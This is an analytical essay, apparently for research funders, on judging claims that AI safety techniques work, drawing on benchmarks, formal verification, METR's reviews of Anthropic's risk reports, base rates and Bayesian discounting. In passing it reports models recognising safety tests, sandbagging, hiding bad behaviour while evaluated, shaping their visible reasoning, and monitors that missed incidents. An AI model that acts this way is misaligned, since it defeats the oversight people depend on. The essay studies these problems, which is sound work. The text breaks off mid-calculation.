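Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Some other benchmarks correlated only weakly with capability. On a test of dangerous knowledge about weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior researcher, had helped to create ETHICS, so the results did not simply promote the team's own benchmarks.

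A company could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and, in good faith, announce progress in safety without having done any safety research. Comparing models of similar ability with and without the technique prevents this mistake. *Teaching Claude Why* largely passes this check, because the experiments behind the fall from 22% to 3% started from the same model.

A model with fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever caused the improvement, and for a user that may be all that matters. But if the score will rise anyway as companies build better models, a funder's grant to raise it would achieve very little.

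Correlation with capability also has limits as a filter. A useless benchmark that gave every model a random score would have almost no correlation with capability. A high correlation among existing models shows only that developers had not yet separated safety scores from capability, not that no technique could. The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, can also turn ability into a good safety score by recognising the test.

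### Formal verification of software

Formal verification of ordinary software is a much more encouraging case. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Such a proof can cover all inputs, not just the ones tested.

Proofs of this kind used to take a great deal of work. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible, finished the main proof in 2009 after roughly 20 person-years, or about 25 including design, documentation and programming. The group estimates that doing everything again would take fewer than ten, because so much of the effort went into research and new tools. That lower figure is a fairer baseline for judging what AI has added.

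In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Language models often make things up, but Kleppmann argued that this hardly matters for proofs, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a project with a company called Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, compared with 200,000 for seL4. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a model may write much longer proofs than a person would, but it gives an idea of how little work each line now takes.

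#### What the proofs cover

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs with unusual inputs to see whether they break. For each library, engineers had already written at least one harness, a short program that passes an input to the library and checks for errors. Claude proved that a harness would finish without a crash, memory error or failed check on any input below a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 MB. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established the same result.

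But *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that the harness is also the only specification of what each library should do, and questions whether harnesses built for testing suit that purpose. For example, a decompression library that turned every file into a blank page would never crash. Some harnesses would catch that error because they compress a file, decompress it and check that the result matches the original, but others check much less. The seL4 proof covered far more, since it showed that the code does what a full specification describes "and nothing more", so its 20 person-years for one kernel can't be directly compared with a single project for 123 libraries.

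Even the seL4 researchers warn about specifications. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* says that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

The library proofs also concern a mathematical model of a computer, and that model can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the standard model of the RISC-V processor that the proofs relied on. The finished proofs show that the kernel won't crash, but they don't show that one program can't read another's data, which is the guarantee an engineer would most want when confining an untrustworthy AI agent.

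The use of RISC-V is itself a limitation, because most servers and desktop computers use other chips. This limitation is already shrinking. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a program on x86, which is far more common. Leip's company, Zellic, believes it is the first published proof to cover an x86 program from start to finish. The proof covers one program rather than 123, and experts guided the models.

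Three groups therefore reported substantial results within about two months, which is good evidence that the approach works for people other than its inventors. Zellic and Anthropic both have something to sell, but that matters less here than usual because anyone with the files can rerun the checker. However, rerunning it doesn't show whether the specification was worth proving.

Such proofs are still some way from the "mainstream" use Kleppmann described. The 123 libraries are roughly an eighth of the about 1,000 projects that OSS-Fuzz covers, and the cost of generating the proofs remains an obstacle. We also can't infer from the libraries Claude completed how often it would succeed on a library chosen at random. Still, a year ago most developers could not have considered such a proof. A funder who had heavily discounted every claim about safety-related technology would have badly underestimated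 this one.

Most AI safety techniques have no equivalent of the proof checker. Formal verification can help secure the software around an AI model, such as the programs that keep an agent off the internet. But nobody knows how to specify "does not deceive its users" for the model itself in a form that a proof checker could use.

### When an auditor agrees that risk is low

A developer that wants to claim its models are safe therefore has to argue the case in prose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does this at length. On misalignment, it argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report,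 notes that the previous rating was "very low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

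The reason for the verdict matters as much as the verdict. A rough way to break down the risk is

risk = P(model is misaligned) × P(it could cause a catastrophe, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

With invented values of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If a stronger model raises the 1% to 40% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2%, which is 40 times as high. The safety techniques have not got worse, but they were not what had kept the risk low. Anyone who cites METR's agreement as evidence that alignment techniques have matured has therefore misread it.

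A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used the same reasoning, relying on what Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could not do when it accepted that the risk from them was low. The support from such limits may be weakening. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found catastrophic risk to be low, but judged it plausible that models covered by the report had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

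The October review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed its argument but did not test the models. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The non-public examples they saw made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

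Anthropic had already found one such weakness itself. According to the blogger, the August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led the company to raise its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. Its first search for the break-ins described above had also missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident only while assembling records for METR.

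As capabilities grow, developers will have to rely more on safeguards of this kind. One of the most important is reading a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this is becoming less dependable, partly because models can better control what that reasoning shows.

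## Which success rate applies to AI safety claims

A funder who wants a starting probability for the next claim has to decide which past cases it resembles. The probability depends largely on that choice, because historical success rates range from about 5% to more than 80%. AI agents can now write in bulk the kind of software proof that used to take experts years, but OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, and at most two of 34 re-examined defences were as strong as their inventors had claimed.

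### The rates side by side

Most of these rates come from medicine, military technology and other fields far from AI safety, but one comes from interpretability. In December 2022, Nanda proposed 200 concrete open problems for the field. By January 2025, 29 of them, or 14.5%, counted as solved in Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved* (2023), a play-money prediction market. The criterion was loose, since a problem counted as solved once the public list recorded any work on it, but researchers may also have solved problems without updating the list.

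| Past cases, and who counted them | What counted as success | Time allowed | Number of cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury drugs that had reached human trials (Entwistle and colleagues) | First drug of its kind to win approval for that injury | No fixed limit | 83 | 4% |
| Promising discoveries (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues) | Licensed clinical use | About 20 years | 101 | 5% |
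| Therapies tested in animals (Ineichen and colleagues) | Regulatory approval | At least 10 years | 281 | 5% |
| Defences against adversarial inputs (Athalye, Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues) | As strong as claimed when outsiders attacked | Tested after publication | 34 | At most 6% |
| Forecasts for the US Defense Department, over 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Happened within 30% of the forecast's span | Over 10 years | Part of about 300 | 14% |
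| Interpretability problems (Manifold) | Some recorded work | 2 years | 200 | 14.5% |
| Technology forecasts (Mullins) | Happened within 30% of the forecast's span | At least 10 years | 128 | 37% |
| Forecasts for the US Defense Department, up to 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Happened within 30% of the forecast's span | Up to 10 years | Part of about 300 | 38–39% |
| Technologies on Gartner's charts (The Economist) | Wide use | No fixed limit | Over 200 charted by 2016 | 20–70% |
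| 2001 magazine picks not yet in wide use | Wide use | 25 years | 8 | 25–75% |
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations (Albright) | A panel judged that it had arrived | 33 years | 100 | 45%; about 80% in computing |
| Military forecasts for 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | One qualified, purchasable or experimental system anywhere | 20–30 years | 81 | 76%; 87% in information technology |

An average of these figures would be meaningless. For example, the plain average of 5% for the 281 therapies and 76% for the 81 military forecasts is about 41%, but pooling all 362 cases gives 21%, only because the therapy team happened to collect more cases.

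The outcomes also differ too much to combine. A licence means a regulator judged a drug safe and effective enough for patients, while Kott and Perconti counted one experimental system in any developed country as a success. If approval for any condition in any country counted as success, the injury drugs' rate would rise from 4% to 49%.

Success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) started from all 2.4 million medical studies published between 2011 and 2020, so the share it traced into practice was only 1.5%. The 101 discoveries had a higher success rate partly because their authors had already seen a possible treatment in them.

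At the other extreme, Luu's *Futurist predictions* scored the economist Bryan Caplan's predictions as 100% accurate. Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of people's bad bets. The programmer Steve Yegge, who drew on deep knowledge of the software industry, scored 50%. These scores don't show that Caplan knows more about the future than Yegge does.

A funder can still combine rates if the weights reflect how closely the new claim resembles each class. Suppose the funder thinks a technique is 60% likely to behave like a promising medical discovery (5% success rate) and 40% likely to behave like one of Kahn and Wiener's innovations (45%). The combined rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 45% = 21%. The weights are guesses, but others can see and dispute them.

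### Why software might do better than medicine

A drug needs trials in people, a regulator's approval and a factory, whereas a linear probe is a list of numbers that an engineer can copy into a running product and a team can test on a huge number of prompts overnight.

This is a good reason to expect faster results, but a weaker one to expect more successes. Trials delayed good drugs but also exposed bad ones. If doctors could have used the 101 discoveries without trials, many more than five would have reached patients, and a lot of the extra ones would probably have been useless. Similarly, a company can adopt a safety technique more easily without a regulator, but that doesn't make the technique more likely to work.

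Computing forecasts also have the best record in the table. But in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Anthropic's expectation that it could scale SAEs to a commercial model, which came true within eight months, was about the technology, whereas a claim that SAEs will make models safer is about its effects.

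Wise also found that specific expertise didn't make predictions more accurate. If that holds for AI safety, a claim about interpretability is no more likely to be right because a leading researcher in the field made it. However, the finding is old, and AI experts recently predicted AI progress better than superforecasters and the public did.

The best argument for a higher rate is that AI can now do part of the work. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Assuming the chance was the same in each year that the problems stayed open, that is about 6% a year over 15 years. AI solved one of the problems within a year. This fits the wider pattern of AI research moving faster than experts expected, though one surprise can't prove a 6%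 forecast wrong.

How much this speeds up safety research is less clear. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of a well-known set of AI forecasts, gives one author's median estimate that AI assistance made coding twice as fast, with a lower bound of 1.04 times, or almost no speedup. Even if AI doubles coding speed, a five-year project that is half coding still takes three years and nine months, because the other half gets no faster.

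### Why safety tools might do worse than other software

Developers of a spam filter can check its results by reading the messages, but developers of a tool for finding misalignment often have no answer to check against. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment as a "latent property" of a model's computation, which need not be observable. Under this definition, a model that schemes internally is misaligned even if its answer looks harmless. The definition seems right, but it means that nobody can list all the misaligned computations in a real model, so researchers can count a tool's misses only for flaws they planted themselves.

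In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception-detection team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues that without a reliable way to detect deception, developers can't trust evaluations to show what a model is disposed to do. The team notes that if a model *sandbags*, or deliberately does badly, on a test of its abilities, developers can train it further on correct answers, which tends to bring out the ability it was hiding. The team says it is unclear whether anything similar exists for tests of alignment. Although the team wants this research to succeed, it writes that the research "is not there yet".

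New models may also arrive faster than anyone can validate a tool. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool has an 80% chance of still working each time a developer replaces the model it monitors, and that this happens five times in two years. The chance that the tool works throughout is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Any rate much below 100% would also shrink quickly over repeated replacements. Retraining the tool for each model would help, as it does for linear probes, but the team would then have to validate it again each time.

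Even careful validation can be misleading if a model can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because it may have learned only to suppress a bad behaviour during tests. Medicine has no good equivalent, since a tumour can't detect a trial and respond to it.

The person making the claim often sells the product. Goodfire's founder Eric Ho predicts on *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. The prediction is good for Goodfire's business whether or not it comes true. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for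 actual safety". The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so its choice of what to grade isn't neutral either.

People who make sincere claims can also be too confident. According to a review that Muehlhauser cites, untrained people who felt 90% sure of their answers to medium or hard general-knowledge questions were right only 70–80% of the time. The professional forecasters Kahn and Wiener seem to have been even more overconfident.

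The strongest of these objections, the lack of answers to check against, doesn't apply equally to every technique. People can label examples of requests for help with a cyberattack, so a misuse probe that detects them can be checked against known answers. For such a probe, 30–40% is a reasonable starting rate for eventual maturity. For a scan that is supposed to find most hidden problems, including ones nobody has thought of, the rate should be much closer to the 5% for medical discoveries. For a typical technique that works in its inventors' laboratory but has had little outside testing, 20% seems defensible, if slightly generous.

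The starting rate should also depend on what the technique is claimed to do. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda argues that no single approach will guarantee alignment, so developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. Two safeguards that miss 30% and 40% of attacks will together miss only 12% if their mistakes are unrelated. A technique can therefore be mature enough to serve as one safeguard among several long before it is mature enough to clear a model for release, so the claim that it can serve as one safeguard deserves a higher starting rate. But the safeguards may well fail together, since an attack disguised well enough to fool one detector often has a better chance against the next. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also pointed out that "detection is not prevention", because someone still has to act on the warning.

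### The chance of arriving on schedule

A 20% chance of ever maturing is not a 20% chance of maturing by the promised date. To get the second figure, a funder also needs an estimate of the delay. Let *m* be the share of techniques that ever mature, and *d* the median delay in years among those that do. The simplest assumption is a *constant hazard*, which means that a technique destined to mature is equally likely to do so in each month until it does. Half of these techniques mature within *d* years and three quarters within 2*d*. Then

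P(mature within *t* years) = *m* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*))

With *m* = 20%, a median delay *d* of five years and a deadline two years away, the chance is 0.20 × (1 − 2^(−2/5)), or about 5%. If the median delay is one year, the chance is 15%. These inputs are illustrative, like all those in the table below.

| Median delay among techniques that mature | Chance within 2 years if 20% ever mature | Chance within 2 years if 50% ever mature |
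|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 38% |
| 2.5 years | 9% | 21% |
| 5 years | 5% | 12% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% |
| 24 years | 1% | 3% |

The two longest delays come from medicine. The median wait for approval after a first animal study was ten years, and *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited study in people. Software should be much faster, so the upper rows are more relevant to AI safety. They also show how much faster research could improve the odds. If AI halved the whole delay from five years to two and a half, the chance of meeting a two-year deadline would rise from 5% to 9%. If AI doubled only the speed of coding, and coding was half the work, the chance would be about 6%.

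Even with a one-year delay, the probability can't exceed 20%, because four in five of these techniques never mature. Someone who thinks a claim has a 50% chance of coming true within two years must therefore believe that well over half of such techniques eventually mature, or that almost all of those that mature do so quickly, or both. Those two beliefs are easier to debate separately than as a single intuitive estimate.

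A constant hazard probably overstates the chance of success by short deadlines. With a five-year median, it puts 24% of the eventual successes in the first two years, but a technique that still needs a bigger experiment, an outside replication and a trial in a live product can hardly finish all three next month. Some real forecasts were also more precise than this model implies. Kott and Perconti cite validation studies in which ten-year-ahead forecasts of when a technology would reach 30% adoption were off by an average of about three years in one direction and one in the other. If most techniques with a five-year median arrived that close to the fifth year, almost none would be ready in two. The model understates the chance of early success for a technique that has passed every test and is waiting for a scheduled launch.

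A delay is evidence that a technique may never mature. If 20% of techniques eventually mature, half of them within five years, then after five years 10% have matured, 10% still will and 80% never will. A technique that has not matured by then has an 11% chance (10 in 90) of ever doing so. When a laboratory misses a 2027 date and replaces it with 2029, its claim that the technique will mature has become less likely to be true, unless the laboratory has new evidence.

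### How much new evidence should change the estimate

The starting rate is what a funder believes before looking closely at the technique. Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move it. The key quantity is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the evidence would turn up for a sound technique than for an unsound one:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if sound) / P(evidence if unsound)

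If a technique has a 20% chance of being sound, evidence that is four times as likely to appear for a sound technique as for an unsound one raises that chance to 50%. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 techniques are sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones pass a test. Then 16 sound and 16 unsound techniques pass, so a technique that passes has an even chance of being sound.

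The same test must also be able to lower the estimate, because a test that would leave a funder equally optimistic whether a technique passed or failed provides no evidence. Four sound techniques and 64 unsound ones fail this test, so a failure lowers the chance that a technique is sound from 20% to 4 in 68, or about 6%.

One good result doesn't settle the dispute over reference classes. Evidence that quadruples the odds of success raises a starting rate of 5% to only 17%, but a starting rate of 45% to 77%.

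A successful independent replication can justify a ratio of four or more, particularly if the outsiders chose their own tests and would have published a failure. Unsound techniques should often fail such checks, as most of the 34 re-examined defences did. But all 34 had presumably done well in their inventors' own tests, because otherwise they would not have been published. If sound and unsound techniques both pass their inventors' tests nearly every time, passing has a ratio close to one.

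A win over a strong baseline is also good evidence, because it is hard to achieve by accident. The strength of the baseline matters a great deal, since the SAE probes' advantage vanished against stronger baselines. A win over a weak baseline might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a probability of 20% to only 27%.

Predictions made in advance are valuable because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. If Google DeepMind's prediction about SAE detectors and unfamiliar jailbreaks had come true, it would have been better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards. A prediction also has to be risky. Nearly any technique would find some features that look sensible, so predicting that it will do so provides very little evidence.

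An award is weak evidence that a technique is sound, with a likelihood ratio only slightly above one, because editors look for techniques that are important and exciting, and unsound techniques can be both. If 50% of sound candidates and 40% of unsound ones would win, an award raises the probability that a technique is sound from 20% to 24%. A press release is even weaker evidence, because a company with something to sell would probably issue one whether or not the technique was sound, though the experiment it announces may be stronger evidence.

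Pieces of evidence can each multiply the odds that a technique works only if they are independent. Two independent results that each multiply the odds by four would raise the estimate from 20% to 80%. But if both teams used the same flawed benchmark, the second result adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near the 50% that the first result supports. A funder also shouldn't count the same fact twice. If the 20% is already the success rate for techniques that worked in their inventors' laboratory, this technique's success there is no reason to raise the estimate.

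### What forecasters expect

A funder can also compare an estimate with those of people who have no stake in the technique. The largest relevant group is the published AI researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In that survey, 912 researchers estimated how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Only 20% thought it more likely than not, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning 10–40%. The median was about even odds that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

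These answers are consistent with a low success rate for the next few years, but they are about three years old, and AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics have since proved far too cautious. The standard is also demanding, since a user would need a correct account of how the system makes decisions internally, and a tool could fall well short of that and still detect a dangerous model.

Newer figures come from prediction markets, mostly on Manifold. The busiest of these markets, with 789 traders, is Yudkowsky's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. It resolves to yes if anyone finds a pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. A stored fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location doesn't count, because programmers could already represent facts like that. In May 2026, the price implied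 a 26% chance. Since one discovery would be enough, a yes would be a scientific milestone but not a sign of practical maturity. Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist, alone decides the result, so traders are partly betting on his judgement.

Traders were more optimistic in Manifold's *AI honesty #3*, a market on whether interpretability tools will be able to detect deception by 2027. The price was 48% in December 2025. But the market's creator said a tool with almost no false alarms would count if it caught 30% of deceptions. That bar is low, because if one model in five is deceptive and a scan catches 30% of the deceptive ones, a clean scan lowers the chance of deception only from 20% to 15%. The market also had only 17 traders. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers the whole site and is weak evidence about a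 market this small.

Another small market, on Manifold, allows a comparison with Funk's count of technologies by sales. In September 2025, its 16 traders gave a 5% chance that some company will earn $1 billion or more in revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, and about a 30% chance that one will earn at least $100 million. The comparison is only rough because Funk's $1 billion threshold applied to a whole technology, which could pass it without any single company doing so.

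Some questions are too badly designed to help. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2*, about a small language model from 2019, stood at 33% in April 2026 with eight traders. That could mean a third of the work is done, as the title suggests. Under the rules, it could also be the chance that researchers will generally agree by the closing date in 2055 that they understand most of the model. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* has a clear answer, and in 2024 its 75 forecasters expected about 7,000 papers from 2021 through 2026, but the number of papers doesn't measure whether the techniques work.

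Forecasts that use strict rules for success have a different problem, because they underestimate practical use. In mid-2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how likely various AI safety projects were to achieve documented adoption by the end of 2028. Its *AI safety grant donor forecasts* says that many organisations already privately use tools from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds software for examining AI systems. That use would count only if two of them named the tools in an official evaluation. A project can therefore miss the target even though people rely on its work.

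None of these markets is about Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Large real-money markets cover many subjects, but *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* cites the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that their accurate forecasts are rarely important. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a way to write better questions. Researchers interviewed experts to find events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Judging by eight superforecasters' answers, the resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight people are a small sample, but the method would suit the 2027 goal. One question might be whether an outside team using interpretability tools will find at least 40 of 50 flaws hidden in Anthropic's newest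 model, and more than a team that can only talk to the model.

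## How funders can discount a claim of maturity

A funder usually compares several proposals and supports the one that promises most. Even if every applicant is honest and their estimates are right on average, the winner will usually deliver less than it promised. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

### Why the most impressive claim tends to disappoint

Every estimate contains some error, and a proposal is more likely to rank first if its error is in its favour. Suppose three techniques are equally good, and each team's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 techniques, it will be too high by about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

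The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, someone who picks the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, but overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.07. These figures come from a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, who had originally published 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in their simulation.

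The funder may still have chosen well. Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the "curse" lies in expecting too much from the choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the highest one is the best bet.

Funders can choose the wrong technique when some estimates are much less reliable than others. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately marked 50. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest was 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, so anyone who picked the one marked 60 got five fewer than the accurately labeled box held. A technique with one spectacular result from a small trial is like the box marked 60, because its estimate is high but unreliable.

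In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated the same problem with 30 imaginary charities. Half were well studied and half were speculative. The two groups were equally good on average, but the estimates for the speculative group had errors four times as large. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time. A donor who chose the well-studied charity with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

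### Shrinking a claim towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the claim as one piece of evidence and combine it with what the funder already knew about similar techniques. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the combination is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × claim + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

*w* = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

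The prior mean is the average true value of comparable techniques, and the prior variance measures how much those values differ. The error variance measures how far claims of this kind tend to be from the truth. A larger error variance reduces the weight *w* and moves the estimate closer to the prior mean.

Suppose a typical technique has a value of 1, the prior variance is 1, and a team claims a value of 5. The evidence is thin, so the error variance is 4. Then *w* = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The table shows how better evidence changes the result.

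| Claimed value | Error variance | Weight on the claim | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

A well-tested technique with a claimed value of 3 therefore ranks above a poorly tested one with a claimed value of 5. In titotal's simulation, the unadjusted ranking led to the wrong kind of charity about 70% of the time, while the adjusted ranking led to the right kind about 75% of the time.

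In practice, nobody knows the two variances. A company that runs many online experiments can estimate them from its own records, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method for this setting that shrinks some results more than others. A funder of AI safety research has much less data. It could compare inventors' figures with those that outsiders later obtained, but outsiders have checked few techniques.

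The formula also assumes that claims are right on average. If teams in a field typically overstate their results by 1, perhaps because they all use the same easy benchmark, the funder should subtract 1 before applying the weight. The claim of 5 then becomes 4, and the estimate falls from 1.8 to 1.6.

### GiveWell's discount for deworming

The charity evaluator GiveWell applies an unusually explicit discount to programmes that treat children for parasitic worms. Much of the case for these programmes rests on one randomised trial in Kenya, in which treated children had incomes about 10% higher as adults. Before seeing this result, GiveWell thought an effect of about 1% was plausible. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that GiveWell's best guess afterwards was 1.4%. GiveWell therefore multiplies the trial's result by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment.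 The factor is its guess at how much of the effect would appear in a perfect version of the same experiment.

GiveWell reached this figure partly by informal judgement, but the formula above gives the same result with a weight of about 0.04 on the trial: 0.04 × 10.9% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 1.4%. When Cohen adjusted each follow-up survey separately, the largest effect got the largest discount. The survey after about ten years had found an effect more than three times as large as the one after 20 years, and Cohen multiplied the first by 0.07 and the second by 0.19. If a funder cut every claim by the same percentage, the most extreme claims would still look the best by a wide margin.

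The 13% figure seems current. It appeared in titotal's article in February 2026, and GiveWell did not revisit the income effects when it reviewed its Indian deworming grants for its *Lookback* (2025). Cohen recommended a further 10% cut because the benefit may fade over time.

GiveWell also adjusts for where the programme will run. Worms were extraordinarily common during the Kenyan trial, partly because of an El Niño event, so GiveWell lowers the expected benefit in places with fewer infections. A funder of safety research likewise has to ask whether a result would hold up if someone repeated the experiment and whether it would carry over to a different model.

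GiveWell continued to fund deworming despite an 87% cut. Treatment costs only around $1 per person, according to SoGive, a charity analyst that has replicated GiveWell's analysis. In May 2025, GiveWell (2025) recommended continued support in four Nigerian states, where it had previously estimated that the programme did 11 to 15 times as much good as giving people the money, above its usual threshold of ten times. GiveWell is nevertheless winding down its deworming work, partly because the grants take a lot of staff time.

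Funders shouldn't copy the 0.13 figure, because it depends on how implausible a 10% rise in income seemed to GiveWell. They also shouldn't apply the general formula on top of such an adjustment without checking for overlap, because titotal notes that both partly correct for lucky trial results, so using both in full would correct for the same luck twice. GiveWell believes its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the optimizer's curse, but titotal suspects that GiveWell still favours uncertain programmes, since it examines each one separately and doesn't adjust for choosing the programmes with the highest estimates.

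### The British Treasury's uplifts

Governments have a similar problem with the cost of roads and buildings. Planners usually total the expected cost of each part and add a contingency, often 10%, which *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* calls arbitrary. *Reference class forecasting* starts from the overruns on similar past projects instead.

The British Treasury requires officials to adjust their estimates for optimism. Departments should use their own records if they have them, and the Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* provides generic percentages for those that don't. The table gives some of its ranges.

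| Type of project | Increase in capital cost | Increase in duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

Research on a safety technique most resembles the last row. At the top of the range, a team that asks for £1 million and two years would need £3 million and just over three years.

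Officials can reduce the uplift as they deal with specific risks. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* describes an unusual engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million and a 66% uplift, for a total of £166 million. The planners then spend £10 million to remove a risk that would have added £30 million. This reduces the uplift from £66 million to £36 million and raises the basic cost to £110 million, for a new total of £146 million. A funder could treat a safety technique the same way. If part of the discount reflects doubt about whether the tool works on newer models, a good test result on a newer model should remove that part and leave the rest.

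Themsen (2019) acknowledges in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* that earlier research had found reference class forecasting makes cost estimates more accurate. But more accurate estimates don't necessarily make projects cheaper. If planners estimate a cost of 100 and the project costs 140, the overrun is 40%. If they raise the estimate to 125 and the project still costs 140, the overrun is only 12%. The more accurate estimate helps someone who needs a reliable budget.

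The method doesn't always work. Themsen followed a 23.6 billion kroner Danish project that used it and still failed to meet its objectives, and argues that the people who produce the estimates bring their biases to this method too. One project can't overturn all the earlier findings, but the argument is plausible because somebody has to choose the reference class.

The Treasury's percentages cover projects that cost more or take longer than planned, but the largest risk with a new safety technique is that it never works. A funder needs to apply the percentages to the budget and schedule, and estimate separately how likely the technique is to work.

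### Paying for a test first

A low probability of success does not always mean that the funder should refuse. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 10% chance of returning 60. Funding it outright loses 4 on average:

0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4

Now suppose the funder can spend the first 1 on a test that shows for certain whether the technique will work, and spend the other 9 only if it passes. The average result becomes a gain of 4.1:

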